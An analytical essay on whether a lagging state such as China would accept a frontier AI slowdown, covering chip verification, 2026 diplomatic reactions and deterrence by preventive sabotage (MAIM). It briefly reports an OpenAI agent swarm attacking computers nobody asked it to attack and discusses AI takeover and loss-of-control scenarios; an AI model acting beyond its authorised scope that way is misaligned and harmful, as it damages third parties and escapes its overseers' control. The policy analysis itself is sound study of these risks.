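On-site inspection needs no new technology and has many precedents. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests placing permanent auditors in AI companies, as the United States has done in its nuclear power plants since 1978. The treaty banning chemical weapons goes further and lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used this power, so it's hard to know whether a nuclear-armed state would open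 a secret military site if another member demanded it.

Checking how chips are used is harder, because the same machines can run both permitted and forbidden work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm. Nobody can yet measure in a comparable way whether an AI system is likely to cause harm. In cooperative tests, software that used signs such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic tests against operators trying to mislead it. More dependable methods, such as counting operations inside the chip, could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. The proposed treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*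 (2025) would require owners to switch off chips wherever the available checks were inadequate.

A halt to frontier AI work would need the most intrusive checks. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. Watching only large data centres would therefore miss a lot of research. Scher lists 28 possible checks, including automated review of companies' code, monitoring software on researchers' computers, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. A government that feared espionage would find some of these especially unwelcome. For instance, Scher suggests that offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families might encourage people to come forward, but the lagging state could see this as a foreign scheme to recruit its best scientists.

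### Could checks preserve secrecy?

Many of the researchers who design these systems think technology could reduce this problem. Under one proposal, each AI chip would work alongside a sealed processor that records the chip's activity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that even a military data centre could use such devices, and that only a brief statement of compliance would leave the building. This would work much like the missile sensor of the 1980s.

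To remove the trade-off, such a system would have to hide models, code, training data, any military work and weaknesses in the data centre's defences. This seems possible in principle. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined ways to oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but concluded that states could probably get round the hardware-based checks until researchers made substantial progress.

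A state would find it much harder to hide how many chips it has. A sealed device can show that its own chip complies with the rules, but it provides no information about chips without one. To show that it has no undeclared data centres, a state must account for all its chips, which would reveal how much compute it has. Privacy-preserving technology will therefore do little for a lagging state that mainly wants to hide a shortage of chips.

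The lagging state would also have to trust the devices. UNSCOM monitored Iraqi sites with cameras, and the equipment that relayed their pictures allegedly contained American antennas. A lagging state might suspect something similar of any device the leader helped build. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the devices before use. But some designs would let an outside authority slow chips down or switch them off. Ansari expects many states to reject these designs, even if the engineering is sound, because they would give the authority so much leverage.

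A neutral organisation could instead collect the sensitive information and tell the leader only whether its rival was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off if both states trusted the organisation to be fair and to keep secrets. After the spying reports, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees where possible instead of experts lent by governments. That might have reduced the risk of spying by borrowed staff, but it wouldn't have exposed a hidden antenna.

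### Would it help if both sides were inspected?

Reciprocal inspections would let the lagging state learn about the leader too. This would make the demand less humiliating and let each state retaliate if the other misused what it learned. But Coe and Vaynman get similar results from a version of their model in which both states can arm and be monitored. Each must still be open enough to reassure the other without becoming too vulnerable.

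The two states would also have different things to lose. American laboratories probably have more methods worth copying, so the United States might resist Chinese inspectors as strongly as China would resist American ones. But outsiders can already learn a lot about American data centres from permits and company documents, so inspections would probably reveal more new information about where China's chips are and who owns them than about America's. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when the United States, the more open society, favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

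A large gap in compute makes reciprocity even more lopsided. If the leader has 90 data centres and the lagging state has 10 of the same size, an attack on five of them would destroy less than 6% of the leader's compute but half of the lagging state's. Exchanging complete lists of data centre addresses is therefore far more dangerous for the lagging state.

The lagging state would also get less reassurance from inspections. Suppose it has ten data centres, the leader has 90, and inspectors could overlook up to 5% of each country's compute. The lagging state could hide half a data centre, which would hardly matter to the leader, but the leader could hide four and a half, nearly half of the lagging state's total. To reassure both states equally, inspectors would have to account for the leader's chips nine times as precisely, which would mean more intrusive inspections in the United States than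 in China.

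## How did China respond to the 2026 calls to slow AI?

In 2026 many people at the leading American AI companies called for slower AI development. China's reaction is the best recent evidence of how a lagging state thinks about slowing down. But China was responding to a suggestion from company leaders and employees, which the American president and other senior officials opposed, and nobody threatened China with force if it refused.

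A state that faces no threat should refuse any concession that would leave it even slightly worse off, so the reasons Chinese officials, newspapers and researchers gave are more informative than the refusal.

### From an open letter to a request for chip controls

In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said publicly that safety might require deliberately slowing AI development. In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees also asked for verification and for the same rules to bind every company at once. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements. The Chinese government did not comment, and no major policy debate followed.

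That changed on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

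Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Companies would keep training models rather than halt, but they would take enough time to make the models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

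The first two steps of Amodei's plan would slow only companies in the United States and other democracies, so China would gain on them. If the plan had ended there, a Chinese government concerned about relative power might have welcomed it. But *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Amodei also wanted action against Chinese distillation of American models.

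He connected these requests to the slowdown. America's ability to slow down, he wrote, depended on how far its companies were ahead of authoritarian regimes. Suppose American laboratories lead by six to nine months, as Dan Wang estimates, and Chinese laboratories keep up their present pace. American companies can then delay their own progress by six to nine months in total before the Chinese catch up, whether they stop completely or slow down gradually. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. To get that much time without China's cooperation, the United States would need something like the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure. (If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the United States could wait longer.)

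Chip controls can have the same effect on the gap between American and Chinese AI as a Chinese promise to slow down. Suppose both countries normally make one unit of progress a year and the United States is one unit ahead. If American companies work at half speed for a year and Chinese companies don't, the gap shrinks to half a unit. If chip controls also cut China to half speed, the gap stays at one unit, as it would under a mutual slowdown, but China would have had no say in the terms.

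The plan also offered China little in return for cooperating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei summarised the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". On this description, China would face the controls whether or not it cooperated.

### What did officials and state media say?

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The commerce ministry also criticised Amodei's essay. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presented the foreign ministry's comments as a reply to Amodei's request for continued chip restrictions. Amodei had also warned in the essay that a Chinese lead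 in AI would pose a grave danger to the world.

The *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War script", according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Some headlines attributed the phrase to Beijing. The newspaper wrote that the essay looked like a voice of reason but concealed many provisions aimed at containing China. The Communist Party controls the paper, but its editorials don't commit the government to a policy.

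The *Global Times* and *China Daily*, a state newspaper for foreign readers, then published further editorials. They argued that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back with export controls and use the resulting lead to build a global safety regime without China. They also accused American AI companies and the US security establishment of smearing China to justify chip controls, runaway spending and regulations that would protect some American companies from domestic rivals. *China Daily* criticised Americans for treating AI as an "existential, winner-take-all contest".

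Even in this hostile coverage, the experts whom Qi quoted in the *Global Times* on 16 September called for more coordination between major economies and said that zero-sum thinking could split the world's AI supply chain.

Chinese officials also warned that AI is dangerous. On the same weekend as Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Before the September dispute, Premier Li Qiang had told a conference that the world risked "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments were too slow to regulate them (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*).

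The most striking warning appeared in a November article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes the article's account of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, one of the two researchers behind the Carnegie study, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article didn't call for slower development, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

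Simple disbelief in the risks therefore explains the official response poorly. But the Party seems to worry about different risks. A government that fears AI will spread political dissent can regulate what chatbots say to citizens without slowing research.

Sheehan and Zhuang think that officials and state media objected mainly to how Amodei and others talked about China. They argue that when a proposal comes with an attack on the Party, the Party will respond to the attack. Officials' silence about the July letter, which also called for a slowdown, supports this view. But the essay differed from the letter in other ways. It came from the head of a company that had campaigned for chip controls, and it appeared twelve days before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington, when reporters were bound to ask about it.

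The essay is also a poor test of whether chip controls or insults mattered more, because it contained both. A government worried about its future power would resent the request for chip controls however politely Amodei made it, while one worried about humiliation would resent being called a grave danger even if he hadn't mentioned chips.

### Was Washington offering a slowdown?

The American government wasn't offering to slow its own AI development either. On the day Guo answered Amodei, Trump posted that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they created, but that staying ahead of China was important.

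If Beijing had welcomed the plan, it would have sided with an American company against the American government, and it would have had nobody to negotiate with. The *Global Times* treated the disagreement within the United States as superficial, but it mattered a great deal for China's options, because a state can't accept a mutual slowdown that the other government refuses to join.

Palmer (2026), in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, expected little from the September meeting because Trump and Xi had fundamentally different ideas about AI and how to regulate it. If so, they could have failed to agree even if neither feared losing power to the other.

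The US position had softened somewhat by the end of November. The White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. This still fell far short of asking China for a mutual slowdown.

### What did the two governments agree?

Within two weeks of the essay, the Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, at a round of trade talks in New York (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September, along with progress on tariffs and on new councils for trade and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

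In Washington the two sides then agreed to set up a channel to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents, and to hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. A column in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), said the next session would be in November. Bessent, quoted in Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), said the dialogue should protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them.

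Public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Amodei nevertheless applauded the step.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's own short record of the meeting added little detail. The United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China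 just before the summit.

The Caixin column, published five days after the summit, still described the next AI dialogue as scheduled for November. Its author, Gilad Abiri, suggested that the dialogue cover what developers should have to do before they release a system.

Neither government gave up chips or research in any of these agreements. This is what we would expect if the power-shift argument is right, since a state should find it easier to accept terms that don't weaken it. But governments tend to start with easy concessions whatever their motives, and neither one was asking for more. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions could eventually restrain an army, but it would be very hard to verify.

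A government might also be more reluctant to use an incident channel than it was to create one, because warning its rival about a dangerous model means revealing something about what the model can do. It might therefore stay silent about the incidents that matter most, for much the same reason that states resist inspectors.

### Scepticism outside the government

Besides official statements, Sheehan and Zhuang examined state editorials and reporting in China's technology and business press, and spoke with members of the country's AI policy community. They concluded that much of the Chinese technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it outright.

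Some sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Much of the technology and business press coverage was fairly factual, reporting what American executives had said and describing the different camps. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community expressed growing concern about risks from frontier AI and an interest in pacing as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider community is in no way embracing the idea, and they compare its reaction to that in the United States, where the proposal also met a lot of scepticism.

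Scepticism leaves more room for negotiation than rejection does. Someone who doubts Amodei's motives might change their mind if the leader made a real sacrifice, and better ways to verify a slowdown might persuade someone who doubts that it is feasible. Neither would win over a person who opposes any limit on Chinese AI.

The private conversations are the most encouraging part of the study and also the hardest to check. People who talk to an American think tank may be more open to cooperation than their colleagues. Even if they are typical, their views may not reach the Party leaders who would decide. But experts who support pacing have reason to keep quiet in public after state newspapers have called it a plot, so published articles could understate how many there are.

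The reception of an earlier essay by Amodei also suggests that Chinese readers don't automatically dismiss American warnings. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, assessed the risks of advanced AI and argued against selling chips to China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese platform WeChat, published an earnest and faithful summary the next day and called Amodei "gentle". A technology blog doesn't have to defend the country as a ministry does, so the two reactions aren't directly comparable, but some Chinese readers took his warnings seriously despite his views on chips.

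Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond China. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, an American newsletter about Chinese AI, compares the company's policy papers to religious doctrine and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. It criticizes Anthropic's May paper, which contrasts a future in which the United States has a commanding lead with one in which China keeps pace.

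### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese researchers gave their most detailed public answers on 2 December, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published new essays announcing that their companies had slowed some of their work. Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Altman said OpenAI's slowdown had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei also proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

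A leader can slow down voluntarily to show that it doesn't only want its rival to slow down. Anthropic's six-week pause was roughly 15% to 23% of a lead of six to nine months, so it could have given Chinese laboratories noticeable time to catch up if it also delayed the finished model. But Anthropic planned to use part of the pause to make its model weights harder to steal, so a suspicious reader in Beijing could see the pause as another way of protecting the lead.

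The Chinese speakers were not persuaded. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on South China Morning Post reporting, also reports that Gao wanted restrictions only on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not a handful of chief executives. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, where companies must meet strict safety requirements but remain free to innovate.

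These positions partly overlap with Amodei's. Gao's exception for systems that change their own objectives could cover some of the self-improving AI that Amodei wants to limit. In civil aviation, a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until regulators have certified it, which can take years. A comparable rule for AI could slow the release of new models considerably, though companies could still train them as fast as they liked.

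The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not know in advance when one of their models would exceed the limits they had set. If they don't, Gao's approach of applying rules only to such models would take effect too late. A general slowdown doesn't require anyone to identify the dangerous model beforehand, but it also delays harmless ones.

Gao and Gong are senior figures in institutions with close ties to the state, so they are neither government spokespeople nor fully independent experts. The government doesn't seem to have used the forum to publicise a rejection of the calls to slow AI. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), covers remarks by university leaders and a Hong Kong official on trust, cooperation and rules for AI, and doesn't mention the slowdown debate.

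### Did China's reasons match the power-shift argument?

The following table compares the main public objections.

| Speaker | Position | Main reason | Based on fear of a lasting US lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry | Fearmongering harms global governance | Not in the words quoted |
| *Global Times* | State media | The plan conceals an attempt to contain China | Yes |
| *China Daily* | State media | The plan would exclude China from global governance | Partly |
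| Experts quoted by Qi | Experts chosen by state media | Both American camps want to keep US dominance | Yes |
| Gao Wen | Government adviser and researcher | Development comes first | No |
| Gong Ke | Head of a research institute | Evidence and markets should set the pace | No |

Fear of a lasting American lead appears mainly in state media. Faisal attributes it to the foreign ministry too, but Guo doesn't mention it in the quoted remarks. The researchers in Hong Kong mostly objected to slowing a useful technology and to letting American executives decide how fast it should develop. Faisal says they wanted China to choose its own balance between progress and safety. This is an argument about sovereignty, and a country could make it even if the slowdown didn't affect the balance of power.

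No source in the table makes the full power-shift argument, that if China slowed down, it would face harsher American demands later. The *Global Times* comes closest, but a country can dislike being behind without expecting its rival to exploit the gap. Governments may also avoid saying publicly that they fear becoming weak. When Tojo warned that Manchuria and Korea would be at risk next, he was speaking privately to his cabinet. Similar evidence about China would have to come from inside its leadership.

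The complaint that a slowdown would preserve the American lead also depends on China closing the gap, as the *Global Times* insists it is. If the United States is instead pulling away, a mutual slowdown might help China. Over-optimism about catching up, rather than the commitment problem, could therefore lead a Chinese official to reject a deal that would be good for China.

Expectations about how capable AI will become also matter. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect AI to match people at most tasks but not to vastly surpass them. *China Daily*'s complaint about a winner-take-all contest suggests a similar view. People who hold this view should see less danger in falling a year behind than people who expect AI to cross a decisive threshold. They would also see less reason to slow down for safety, so their opposition to a slowdown fits Gao's slogan better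 than it fits the power-shift argument.

### The American worry that China won't reciprocate

Many Americans distrust a slowdown because they expect China not to join it. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: the United States must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but it can't do so unless China does, and China won't, so the United States can't either. Johnson's argument against a moratorium takes the same form.

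Some evidence suggests that China won't slow down. Its foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion, and a government adviser put development first. Some Chinese companies are also pursuing the research that Amodei most wants to restrain. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". China has warned about losing control of AI but so far hasn't called for a slowdown.

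A Chinese government could also agree to a slowdown and then cheat. American companies would find it hard to cheat in secret, because journalists, employees and outside evaluators would notice, and some would talk. China's press is less free, and a small research project needs few chips, so cheating there would be harder to detect. A promise from Beijing would therefore reassure Washington only if inspectors could check it, and China has its own reasons to refuse intrusive inspections.

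How much cheating would matter depends on how quickly the other side noticed. Suppose both countries agree to stop when the United States is six months ahead. If China secretly continued at its normal pace, it would need six months to catch up, so the United States would still be ahead if it discovered the violation after three. If the United States cheated instead, its lead would grow to nine months over the same three months. The lead therefore gives the United States some protection against cheating that China lacks. This protection shrinks if research accelerates, because a cheater then makes more progress in the same time.

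The events of 2026 don't show whether China would reciprocate, because the American government never proposed a mutual slowdown. Its officials cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down, while Chinese state media dismissed the idea as an American attempt to stay ahead. Sheehan and Zhuang's findings suggest that some influential people in China would at least want to discuss a serious offer, especially one that didn't come with tighter chip controls.

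## When would a lagging state escalate instead of merely refusing?

A lagging state that refuses a demand can keep running its data centres and training its next model, leaving the leader to decide whether to carry out its threat. Refusing is usually the easiest response, but it doesn't stop the leader from pulling further ahead. A state that expects to be much weaker in two years may want to act against the leader's AI work now. Preventive escalation means using economic retaliation, sabotage or force to avoid facing a stronger opponent later.

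| Response | Possible effect on the leader's lead | Main risk to the lagging state |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and build on | None directly, though the lagging state may catch up through its own work | The leader carries out its threat or pulls further ahead |
| Economic retaliation | Slows the leader if its industry needs what the lagging state withholds | Lost trade, and sanctions in return |
| Sabotage | Delays the leader's AI projects | The leader finds out and retaliates, perhaps more harshly |
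| Military force | Could cause a longer delay by destroying data centres or chip plants | War, possibly nuclear war |

Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. A strike on a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be far more dangerous, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons and the Emirates and Bahrain do not.

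### When does acting beat waiting?

Escalation makes sense for a lagging state only if it expects to fall further behind, believes the leader's advantage will become decisive, can still prevent that, and can withstand the leader's response. If any of these conditions fails, the state does better to refuse and keep building.

Suppose the lagging state would lose 5, its whole share of the prize in the earlier example, if the American lead became decisive. It thinks there is a 40% chance of this happening, and a 50% chance that sabotage would prevent it. Sabotage is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1, so the state should go ahead only if it expects to lose less than 1 from retaliation. A 2% chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 100 is too much, because the expected loss is 2. A state that was 90% sure the lead would become decisive and 80% sure sabotage would prevent it would gain 3.6, and could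 accept up to a 3.6% chance of the same war.

Because the probabilities multiply, a government with moderate doubts about each of them will usually wait. A state that thinks it is catching up has an even better reason to wait, since it expects to be stronger in any later confrontation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), lists this among the reasons China might not attack American AI projects. If China expects to follow the US quickly, through its own work or by copying, it need not fear a large American lead. However, Delaney adds that China's shortage of compute could leave it behind even if it had the same models.

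A state with less hope of catching up may be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Uncertainty also favours waiting, unless sabotage will soon become much harder. Suppose that sabotage would succeed 80% of the time if the state acted now, that retaliation would certainly cause it a loss of 1, and that the chance of a decisive lead is still 40%. Acting now is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 0.6. If the state instead waits a year and learns whether the lead will be decisive, it can act only if it will be. Waiting is then worth the same 0.4 × (0.5 × 5 − 1) = 0.6, even if sabotage has only a 50% chance of success by that time. (This ignores discounting, and assumes that the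 lead doesn't become decisive during the year.) Acting early is better only if the chance of success will drop below 50%. A state is therefore most likely to escalate when it is about to lose the ability to sabotage the leader, for example because the leader is moving its AI work to protected sites.

Whether a lagging state escalates depends as much on what its leaders believe about AI as on what AI can do. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined the question in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND. According to the newsletter Import AI, they think preventive attacks are most likely if leaders expect advanced AI to quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect whoever gets there first to stay ahead.

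### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will not let a rival reach superintelligence alone. It predicts that states will respond to a bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and that the prospect of sabotage will deter such bids. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

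They start from what a state could do with sole control of superintelligence. It might gain new weapons that let it subdue its rivals in most disputes but not overcome their nuclear deterrents. In the worst case it would gain a "strategic monopoly", the ability to defeat even a nuclear power.

The gap could open quickly through what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival a few months behind would then trail by what used to be several years of progress.

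Rivals have two reasons to fear such a project. If the leader keeps control of its AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Even a fully believable promise not to exploit the lead would address only the first fear, because a well-meaning government could still lose control.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think sabotage is fairly easy, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that a state can't easily hide or defend. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction. They describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and goes on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

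In their view, this deterrent exists by default, but governments have to maintain it. They want states to tell each other what would provoke a response, put data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They have little faith in voluntary halts, because armed forces want the abilities a halt would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

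A lagging state may have a better answer to a demand for a one-sided halt than refusal alone. It could demand that the leader slow down too, and threaten to sabotage the leader's most advanced projects if it doesn't.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

The lagging state can't use this threat well unless it knows how close its rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide, because new algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. A state could mistake a rival's large cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or could miss a breakthrough and respond too late. Spying would help, but a spy who can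 measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival may not tolerate the spying. If each side fears that the other will attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they reply that the race to superintelligence causes this problem whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and regular communication would reduce it. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a lagging state would do before those measures exist. Today a lagging state could estimate the size of an American data centre from outside, but it might know little about the unreleased models inside and could easily overestimate or underestimate their capabilities.

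Another objection is that no clear line separates acceptable AI development from development that justifies sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps. Each step may be too small to be worth a war, as with the salami tactics in Fearon's model.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis had objected that such research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that red lines needn't be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive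 cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test exactly how destructive it would have to be.

Vague red lines can deter, but it is getting harder to tell when a state has crossed a line against autonomous AI research, because AI systems already do some of the work alongside people. If AI's share grows by a few percentage points every month, a rival government may never see a change large enough to justify an attack.

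Sabotage might also only delay a project. The leader could rebuild its data centres, spread training across many sites or move it to better-protected ones. In the example above, where the lagging state saw a 40% chance of losing 5, preventing the danger for certain would be worth 2. If next year's losses count 0.9 times as much as this year's, postponing the danger by a year is worth only 0.2. Delay is much more valuable if the lagging state can use it to catch up. A state six to nine months behind could do so during a one-year delay, though it would have to keep its own projects safe from retaliation.

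The threat may not discourage the leader either. Hendrycks and Khoja quote three RAND researchers, who argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 5 to the leader and sabotage would succeed 80% of the time. Carrying on gives the leader a 20% chance of 5, for an expected value of 1 minus the cost of the attempt, while halting gives it nothing.

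Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the leader isn't deterred. Protecting a project against sabotage takes time and money that the leader would otherwise spend on research. Rivals can also aim their threats at the riskiest methods, which gives the leader a reason to choose safer ones. A leader that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions, and its rivals can then consider stronger measures. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most frontier AI companies plan for AI to take over AI research, so the prospect of sabotage doesn't seem to have deterred those companies.

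The most serious worry is that escalation would run out of control. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers, repeats their criticisms in his own essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He expects a world of mutual sabotage threats to be extremely tense, with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

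Hendrycks and Khoja think that fear of a rival's superintelligence would push states towards conflict anyway, and that an agreed ladder of responses would make that conflict easier to contain. A state could begin with mild interference, which would give its rival time to negotiate before anything worse happened. However, mild interference works as a warning only if the rival notices it and knows who did it, and covert sabotage is meant to prevent both. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need attribution, since the leader loses its project whoever is responsible. That may be true of deterrence, but the leader can't negotiate with a saboteur it can't identify.

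Their example of the American power grid also weakens their argument. If vague nuclear threats have kept rivals from attacking the grid, similar threats could keep China from attacking American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney make this point about a 2018 American policy document, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 42% chance that China would carry out such attacks and a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its proponents predict. These are one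 researcher's rough judgments, and the 42% includes cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, which he considers much more likely than missile strikes.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to the idea that sabotage would be tempting. It models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the race less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

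### Reasons to doubt that it would come to war

Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but give reasons why AI might be different. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders who have never seen it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres might do more damage, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks as harmless as training a computer program.

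Nuclear weapons weaken the case for attack because the leader could retaliate and because the lagging state's own arsenal protects it from the worst consequences of falling behind. If Fearon's argument about countermeasures in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is right, a lagging state could lose the AI race without losing its independence. If it is wrong, the lagging state still faces a difficult choice, because the leader's missiles can destroy its cities today, while an AI that could disarm it might be years away.

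The historical examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give also suggest restraint. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, although everyone understood that the weapons the Soviet Union and China were developing were dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

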